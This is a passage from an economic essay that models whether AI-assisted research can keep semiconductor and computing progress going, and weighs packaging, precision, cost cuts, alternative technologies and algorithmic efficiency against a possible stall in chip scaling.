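- S is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make it 68% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
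- β measures how quickly the work gets harder. Each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β unless research input grows.
- k is a constant.

If hardware improves at a steady rate, the two forces must balance, so λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1. Research input grew by about 7% a year and chip density by 35%, so

β = 7 / 35 = 0.2.

This matches the earlier count of about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort. Bloom and colleagues put β above 3 for the US economy as a whole. By that comparison, chips have been unusually easy to keep improving.

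The estimate depends on whose research belongs in the count. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Density doublings per doubling of effort | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 0.19 |
| Broad count, with conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 | 0.22 |
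| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 | 0.39 |

The last row is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and later became a very large company. The other rows give a β between 0.14 and 0.22. Choosing a different λ changes β but not the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 0.75, β is 0.15, and doubling effort still produces five doublings of density.

GPU data are consistent with this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Tom Davidson's estimate, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022, that one doubling of research produced about 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency (range 4.3 to 7.1). That puts β / λ between 0.14 and 0.23. The model still allows β to be ten times smaller or larger than its central value, which is a reason for caution in using past averages to forecast future hardware.

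The 0.2 already reflects the help that computers gave researchers before 2014. Bloom and colleagues based their count of researchers on budgets, so the count doesn't rise when a researcher gets a faster computer for the same money. Without that help, β would have been higher.

### When progress speeds up

Now let research input depend on the hardware:

S = H × A^α

H is human research effort, and α is the elasticity of research input with respect to computing. Since past help is already in β, α covers only help beyond what engineers used to get. If α is 0.2, doubling computing power does as much for research as hiring 15% more researchers (2^0.2 = 1.15). Putting this into the growth equation gives

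growth rate of A = k × H^λ × A^(λα − β).

If λα is greater than β, the exponent on A is positive, so each improvement in hardware makes the next one come sooner. If λα is smaller than β, the exponent is negative, and progress slows unless people put in more effort. If the two are equal, a constant number of researchers maintains a constant rate of progress.

Suppose human effort stays constant, λ is 1, β is 0.2 and hardware starts out doubling every two years.

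| α | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 years | 173 years |
| 0.1 | 29 years | 58 years |
| 0.2 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 0.3 | 14 years | 7 years |

When α is 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops. When α is 0.3, each doubling takes about 7% less time, and the equation gives infinite computing power after 29 years. Real hardware can't reach that, so one of the assumptions must stop holding before then.

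Even below the threshold, the feedback speeds up hardware progress if research effort keeps growing. Hardware then grows at a steady rate equal to λ times the growth rate of human effort, divided by β − λα. If effort grows at 7% a year, hardware grows at 35% a year when α is 0 and 70% when α is 0.1. A little extra help from computers could therefore offset a large slowdown in the growth of research budgets.

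### Feedback through technology and production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would allow more and better AI, which would design still better chips. They call this the chip technology loop and give it a 65% chance of making progress accelerate without help from other loops.

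The companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the estimate. It uses r, the number of times hardware quality doubles when research input from AI doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the growth equation, r corresponds to λα / β, so this is the same threshold.

They started from an r of about 5 for all research inputs together. They assumed that thinking makes up 60% of these inputs and that laboratories and equipment make up the rest, which lowers r to 3. Better hardware also lets developers train more capable AI, so they doubled r to 6. They then reduced it to 4 because engineers use up the easiest improvements first. Finally, they lowered it a little further because experts think the current technology is nearing its limits.

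The doubling to 6 seems less certain than the rest, because it relies on a separate estimate of how much more useful work a larger AI model does. Without that doubling, the same reduction for easy improvements leaves r at 2, still above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues call the note rough, and their probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also assume that AI fully automates the research, while the agents of 2026 do parts of it.

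Davidson and colleagues describe a chip production loop in which AI and robots mine and transport the materials and build and run the fabs. Twice as many robots can build twice as many fabs and robots, and growth accelerates if the robots also get better. Davidson and colleagues gave this loop an 80% chance of accelerating. They expected it to come last, because robotics has advanced slowly and a fab takes years to build.

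The production loop may matter more for an economic plateau, because research is a small part of the total cost. In the earlier example, a generation costs $60 billion, of which $10 billion is for research and $50 billion is for capacity.

| Case | Fixed cost | Extra margin needed per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Worked case | $60 billion | $13,200 |
| Research costs nothing | $50 billion | $11,000 |
| Capacity costs half as much | $35 billion | $7,700 |

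If customers would pay for only $30 billion of the cost of a new generation of chips, making the research free would not be enough to close the gap. Capacity would also have to become 40% cheaper. Researchers could try to achieve this by finding processes with fewer steps or machines that print more wafers an hour, or they could make the new chips good enough to sell for more. But a faster design program does little to lower the price of a lithography machine.

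Sales can also strengthen the loops, because better computing brings in money for research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined this economic feedback with the technical feedbacks in a formal model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the model, growth keeps accelerating if the feedbacks together overcome the growing difficulty of research. In one simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation elsewhere, made growth infinite within six years. Much of that result comes from software, so it is weaker evidence about chip factories.

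### Test wafers that computers can't replace

Engineers developing a chipmaking process have to make wafers, measure them and find out what went wrong, so they can't do all the work on a computer. Suppose physical experiments take up 40% of a research project's time, and computers can speed up the other 60%. If the computers become ten times as fast, the project takes 6% + 40% = 46% of its old time, so it runs 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast computers would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

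The growth equation gives a more optimistic result. With an α of 0.6, a tenfold improvement in computing raises research input fourfold, and further improvements keep raising it without limit. Holding α constant therefore means assuming that engineers can keep replacing experiments with calculation.

Better computers can shorten hardware research to some extent. A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, so 20 consecutive rounds of experiments take five years. If simulations make half of those rounds unnecessary, the work takes two and a half years. Robots might also run more experiments in parallel. In their 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

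It is far from certain that this condition holds for chip manufacturing. Verkor's processor is no evidence either way, because nobody manufactured it. The masks are more encouraging, because chipmakers used computation to print finer patterns with existing machines. I expect the feedback to be strong in circuit design, weaker in process development and weakest in building fabs.

### Harder steps near the physical limits

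β may also rise as transistors approach the size of a few atoms, and TSMC's own promises suggest that it has. A14 will hold close to 20% more transistors in the same area than N2, about three years later. If research effort still grows by 7% a year, as it did before 2014, it rises by 23% over those three years. One doubling of effort then buys only 0.9 doublings of density, compared with five in the past, and β / λ is about 1.1. Including A13, which according to TSMC will save another 6% of chip area in 2029, gives the same ratio.

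At that value, the feedback would be far too weak even if α were 0.6. AI would have supplied only 60% of the research input, so r would be about 0.5.

Density alone understates the progress, however, because A14 also uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. Computing per watt rises by 33 to 43%, so one doubling of effort yields 1.4 to 1.8 doublings of computing per watt. β / λ is then between 0.57 and 0.71, which puts an α of 0.6 close to the threshold. In Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, and by that measure β would hardly have risen. But those figures include better chip architecture and changes in profit margins. Research spending has also probably grown faster than 7% during the AI boom, which would make all three ratios worse.

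Engineers have passed supposed limits before, as they did with 193 nm light. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current approach. It could improve about a million-fold before nearing Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information. But a 100-fold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, which would take about 13 years at one every two years. After that, better computers would have to help researchers find a different technology, and past data on silicon are little guide to how hard that would be.

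### Layout problems that stay hard

Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* doubts that AI will revolutionise chip design, because placing and wiring a circuit are NP-hard problems, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer. The blog also treats improvements such as Google's 6.2% reduction in wire length as gains that a company can make only once.

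But chip designers have never needed the best possible layout. They use heuristics, methods that find good answers without any guarantee, and these have kept improving as circuits grew from thousands of transistors to billions. NP-hardness limits human designers too, so it gives them no advantage over AI.

A better objection is that the gain comes only once. When a layout is close to the best possible, extra computing can't shorten its wires much further. But every new manufacturing process needs new layouts, so a program that saves months of work saves them again in each generation. Automated design may therefore keep lowering the fixed cost even if better layouts stop making chips faster. Even *Splitting Infinity* forecasts at least 25 more years of innovation in semiconductors.

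### Five to seven years to volume production

According to TSMC's transcript, C.C. Wei told investors in July 2026 that there were "no shortcuts" in the five to seven years a new generation takes to reach high volume. A better chip can help researchers straight away, but the results of their work reach the market years later.

To include this delay in the growth equation, suppose researchers always use hardware six years behind the designs in their laboratories. The feedback then raises the pace of progress in proportion to how fast hardware was improving six years ago, while the growing difficulty lowers it in proportion to how fast laboratory designs are improving now. The pace stops rising once it reaches λα / β times its value six years earlier.

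If λα / β is 1.5, progress can therefore become at most 50% faster every six years. If it is 3, the pace can at most triple, from a doubling every two years to one every eight months. The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it rules out the sudden explosion in the simpler equation.

TSMC develops several generations of chip technology at once, so it can bring out A14 about three years after N2 even though each generation takes a long time to develop. It also says A13 accepts designs that follow A14's rules, so customers can reuse some of their work instead of starting again.

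Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays. They note that a fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks, whereas a new lithography machine must first be built and installed. Design could therefore speed up long before manufacturing does. The company Wei described already used AI tools, which suggests that those tools had not yet removed the slow physical steps.

The feedback could also continue during a stall. Fabs would keep making the newest chips, so the total computing power for research would grow, and better software would get more out of it. If the industry stalled in 2032 and AI found a much cheaper process by 2035, chips from that process would reach high volume between 2040 and 2042 at today's lead times. Customers would have waited about a decade. A plateau would last several decades only if the search for a cheaper process kept failing.

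## Getting more computing without a new chip generation

Even if the search for a cheaper process failed and transistors stayed the same size for 30 years, progress in computing would halt only if premise 5 also held, meaning that nobody found another way to get more computing per dollar. Engineers can already join more chips into one processor, strip circuits down to what a task needs, make existing chips more cheaply, or try to replace the silicon transistor. Programmers can also get the same result from fewer operations.

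To keep computing power doubling every two years through a 30-year stall in chip progress, these routes would have to supply 15 doublings, or a roughly 33,000-fold improvement. A tenfold improvement equals about 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years of progress at that rate.

### Larger packages

A standard lithography machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once. A single chip normally can't be larger than this area of 858 square millimetres, called the reticle limit. Advanced packaging gets around the limit by placing several chips side by side on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, puts stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processors. Data then travels a few millimetres instead of crossing a circuit board, which saves time and energy.

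TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times the size of the reticle limit, and TrendForce (2026) reported in August that more than 98% of them work. In 2025 the company planned to reach 9.5 times the limit in 2027. At its spring symposium, TSMC (2026) added plans for a package 14 times the limit in 2028, with about ten large compute chips and 20 memory stacks, and a wafer-sized system 40 times the limit in 2029.

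A top package of 2029 could hold 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024, according to TSMC's figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* attributes a factor of 4 to smaller transistors. The remaining factor of 12 comes from using 24 compute chips instead of two, which amounts to 3.6 doublings without any shrinking. Designers have to stack chips to fit that many, and the lower chip may overheat. Many designs therefore use the lower layer for memory, which would halve the gain.

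The gain per dollar is much smaller. Tom's Hardware expects such a package to cost about ten times as much as its predecessor from the mid-2020s. If so, a dollar would buy 4.8 times as many transistors. Shrinking accounts for a factor of 4, so packaging contributes a factor of only 1.2, or about 0.3 doublings. This split is rough, because a large package filled with older chips would cost less.

Packaging several small chips together can also save silicon. With one fatal flaw per ten square centimetres, 45% of 800-square-millimetre chips work, compared with 82% of 200-square-millimetre chips. A processor assembled from four of the small chips therefore needs 45% less silicon than one made as a single large chip, though silicon is a small part of an AI processor's cost.

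Packages can keep growing after transistors stop shrinking, but larger ones need more chips, power and cooling, and fewer of them fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer holds fewer than six of the 14-reticle packages, which are each slightly bigger than a CD. 张 reports that TSMC is developing a method called CoPoS, which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers to keep the cost down.

### Specialised circuits and shorter numbers

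A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data around. Engineers can avoid most of this overhead by building the steps of one task directly into the circuit. Markov cited specialised chips that simulated biological molecules 100 times as fast and decoded video 500 times as efficiently. Those gains equal about seven to nine doublings, but each task offers such a gain only once, because little overhead remains afterwards.

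Specialised chips are also expensive to design, and many can't run new algorithms. Thompson and Spanuth calculate that a custom chip keeps its lead for much longer when general-purpose processors improve slowly, so a stall would make specialised chips a safer investment. But AI users have already taken most of the gain from specialised chips by moving to GPUs and Google's TPUs.

AI chips have also gained from lower precision. An AI model consists mostly of stored numbers, each of which a chip can represent with 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the number of bits lets memory hold and deliver twice as many numbers. Multipliers shrink by more than half, because the area of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Epoch AI's price-performance series weights each operation by its number of bits, so this gain came on top of the 49% a year.

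But Nvidia's Blackwell chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, so the number of bits can be halved only twice more before it reaches one. Since models lose accuracy as their numbers get coarser, it seems reasonable to allow for one or two more doublings from lower precision.

Better chip architecture might provide more computing power. Colwell credited it with a gain of about 50 times over 30 years, or roughly one doubling every five years. Designers got many more transistors every few years during that period, so they would probably make slower progress with a fixed number.

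Another option is to save energy by running the same transistors more slowly at a lower voltage. The energy a circuit uses per operation grows with the square of its supply voltage, so a chip running at 0.4 volts instead of 0.8 uses about a quarter as much. Markov put the practical floor at around 0.2 volts and noted that very low-voltage circuits may use 100 times less energy. But these circuits are much slower, so the owner has to buy more chips to do the same work in the same time. That isn't worthwhile when a processor costs $30,000, but it could be if a long stall in hardware progress made chips cheap.

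### Cheaper production of the same chips

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in a Blackwell processor at $2,900 and the packaging at $1,100, while the logic chip accounts for less than 15% of the total production cost. Nvidia's gross margin on the module is about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000.

If the same chip generation stayed on sale for 20 years, competitors would have time to catch up with Nvidia's designs and software, and Nvidia's margin would probably fall. At a margin of 50%, the module would sell for $12,800, so a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computing. Even if Nvidia sold at cost, the one-time gain would be fivefold, or 2.3 doublings.

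Paid-off fabs would help AI buyers only modestly. Even if the logic chip were free, the cost of making a B200 would fall by less than 15%. Cheaper memory would help more. A paid-off fab would make a bigger difference for a phone processor, which doesn't include such expensive memory.

Manufacturers also improve yields and find cheaper methods as they gain experience, but these gains slow over time. Suppose the cost per chip falls by 15% whenever the total number of chips made so far doubles, and a fab produces the same number every year. Starting from five years of output, the next three doublings of that total take 5, 10 and 20 years. Over those 35 years the cost per chip falls by 39%, which is equivalent to 0.7 doublings of computing power per dollar.

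A stall would also save money by letting chips stay in service longer, since no better ones would make them obsolete. At 10% interest, a $32,000 module used for five years costs about $8,440 a year, while a $12,800 module used for ten years costs about $2,080, a quarter as much. Electricity reduces the savings ratio because it adds the same amount to both figures, about $840 a year if the processor and its cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total yearly cost then falls from $9,280 to $2,920, a factor of 3.2, or 1.7 doublings of computing per dollar.

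A whole data center would gain less, as Nesov pointed out. Epoch AI estimated only the cost of the module, and the owner also has to pay for servers, networks and buildings.

### More chips of the same kind

Companies could also make more chips. This would increase the world's computing power but not the amount a dollar buys, so it doesn't count against premise 5. It still matters for forecasting when someone could assemble a machine of a given size.

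Chipmakers are already expanding quickly. Brown (2026) reported in May that TSMC had 18 fabs and packaging plants under construction or just begun, and that in 2025 and 2026 it was building twice as fast as it had on average over the previous seven years. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC plans to expand its 2 nm capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would almost triple it in two years.

Such growth can't last long without more efficient chips, because every doubling of computing power also doubles the electricity the chips use. If AI chips start out drawing 20 gigawatts, they will need 5,120 gigawatts after eight doublings, more than the average of roughly 3,500 that all the world's power stations now produce. Capital would probably run short sooner, because spending on chips can't outgrow the economy for ever, and an economy growing at 3% a year doubles only every 23 years.

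Leaving aside better architecture and lower voltage, which are hard to estimate, the gains per dollar for AI hardware come to roughly the following.

| Route | Doublings per dollar |
|---|---|
| Larger packages | 0.3 |
| Shorter numbers | 1 to 2 |
| Lower margins and longer service, including electricity | 1.7 |
| Production experience over 35 years | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.7 to 4.7 |

Together, these gains come to a factor of 13 to 26, enough to keep up Moore's pace for seven to nine years. Spread over a 30-year stall, they would amount to one doubling every six to eight years. Premise 5 is therefore wrong for the first decade or so of a stall and increasingly plausible after that, unless engineers find a replacement for the silicon transistor.

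### Replacing the silicon transistor

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, but many designs have to stay at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Moving one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room takes at least 74 joules of work. A superconducting circuit must therefore use less than a seventy-fifth of the energy of an ordinary one to save any energy overall. Real refrigerators need several times the theoretical minimum work, so in practice the circuit must use even less.

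Reversible computing is meant to avoid Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. An ordinary logic gate discards information, since its inputs can't be worked out from its output alone. A reversible circuit keeps that information and so could in principle use less energy than the limit. Markov described superconducting circuits that had done this in a laboratory, but they apparently couldn't be scaled up to a useful size. He also pointed out that ordinary chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them. Even if reversible logic eliminated every other loss, a chip would still use that share of its former energy.

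Optical computing uses light instead of electric current. Light carries data over long distances with little loss, but beams hardly affect each other, so it is hard to make one beam switch another. Computers are starting to use optics as a better way to connect silicon chips. TSMC says an optical link inside the package is twice as power-efficient as a plug-in module on the circuit board and has a tenth of the delay. It planned to start producing these links in 2026.

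Laboratories have made progress since Markov's 2014 review, but none of these technologies has displaced silicon in mainstream processors. This is partly because a new technology has to outperform the chips on sale when it reaches the market, not the ones on sale when its development began. For example, a laboratory device that might offer ten times as much computing per dollar as today's silicon, but needs eight years to reach the market, would have to compete with the silicon chips sold eight years from now.

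| Silicon over those eight years | Newcomer's computing per dollar compared with silicon |
|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 0.6 times |
| Doubles every five years | 3.3 times |
| Stalls, but becomes 2.5 times cheaper | 4 times |
| Stalls at the same price | 10 times |

Markov pointed out that in chip design, continual improvements to ordinary circuits make it harder for alternatives to compete. A stall would mostly remove that difficulty. A company selling an alternative would still face an incumbent that can afford to cut prices, as Nvidia could with an 80% margin. It would also have to recover its fixed costs from few sales at first. A $10 billion development programme adds $100,000 to the cost of each processor if the company sells 100,000 of them, and $1,000 if it sells 10 million. Programmers would also have to rewrite decades of software unless the new machine could run the old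 programs.

The newcomer would therefore probably start with customers who value something silicon can't give them, such as an operator who can't get any more electricity. If progress stalled because the next silicon step was too expensive, while demand for computing stayed strong, investors would have good reason to fund alternatives, but if it stalled because demand was weak, the alternatives would be short of money too. A plateau that lasted for decades is therefore more likely to come from weak demand than from expensive fabs alone.

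### More efficient algorithms

A better algorithm lets the owner of a chip do more with it. In AI, this has recently been the fastest way to get more computing without a new chip generation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on the models of the AI company Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years.

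Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

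Anthropic has been lobbying for laws that apply to developers at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, so these figures support its policy. The figures also cover only the training runs themselves. Kaplan wrote that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

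Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of progress from outside the companies. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each model and described it as

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b,

where b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a company had trained with the same recipe, so that the amount of computing was the main difference. This gave a k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

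e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6.

Algorithms improve by an estimated 2.6 doublings a year, compared with about 0.6 for the price-performance of AI chips. At this rate, algorithms would take less than six years to supply the 15 doublings lost in a 30-year stall. But the estimate is based on only three families of models and ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

It is also unclear whether algorithms would keep improving if computers stopped improving. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than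 10.

Most of the remainder came from changes that help more on larger computers. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage at once. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the computing that an LSTM did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a stricter level. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and leading models have many thousands of times more.

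Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress on small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing required 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their tests used only public data and methods, so they may have missed some of the AI companies' best ideas.

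In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this dependence on scale makes little difference. He guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, and that their training runs grow only a little in that time. In his hypothetical example, an algorithm that looks 3.3 times as efficient on this year's larger training run is still 2.5 times as efficient on last year's. But he was asking about a rapid burst of software progress. If hardware stalled for several decades, the lost gains would add up.

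If hardware stalled, researchers would also have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the computers they already had. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have developed algorithms for large machines because they expected machines to keep growing.

The same paper gives a simple formula for an extreme case of algorithms that need large machines:

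capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more computing. But if T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000, whereas with the old algorithms it would have reached only 20,000. In this case, better algorithms make additional hardware more valuable.

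Research itself can have the same effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

If AI systems do ten times as much research work on the same hardware, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. Each additional chip for experiments also adds about 3.5 times as much progress as before, so a company has a stronger reason to buy more.

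Better algorithms can also reduce the need for chips. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, training a model only as capable as last year's takes a sixth of the computing. Whether total chip sales rise or fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, and the short-run estimates for AI are too close to 1 to tell. If demand is inelastic, better software could help stall hardware progress by reducing the sales that pay for the next generation of chips. AI users might barely notice, because their systems would keep improving, but anyone who needed a fixed calculation, such as a detailed simulation of a brain, would gain nothing from a more efficient language model.
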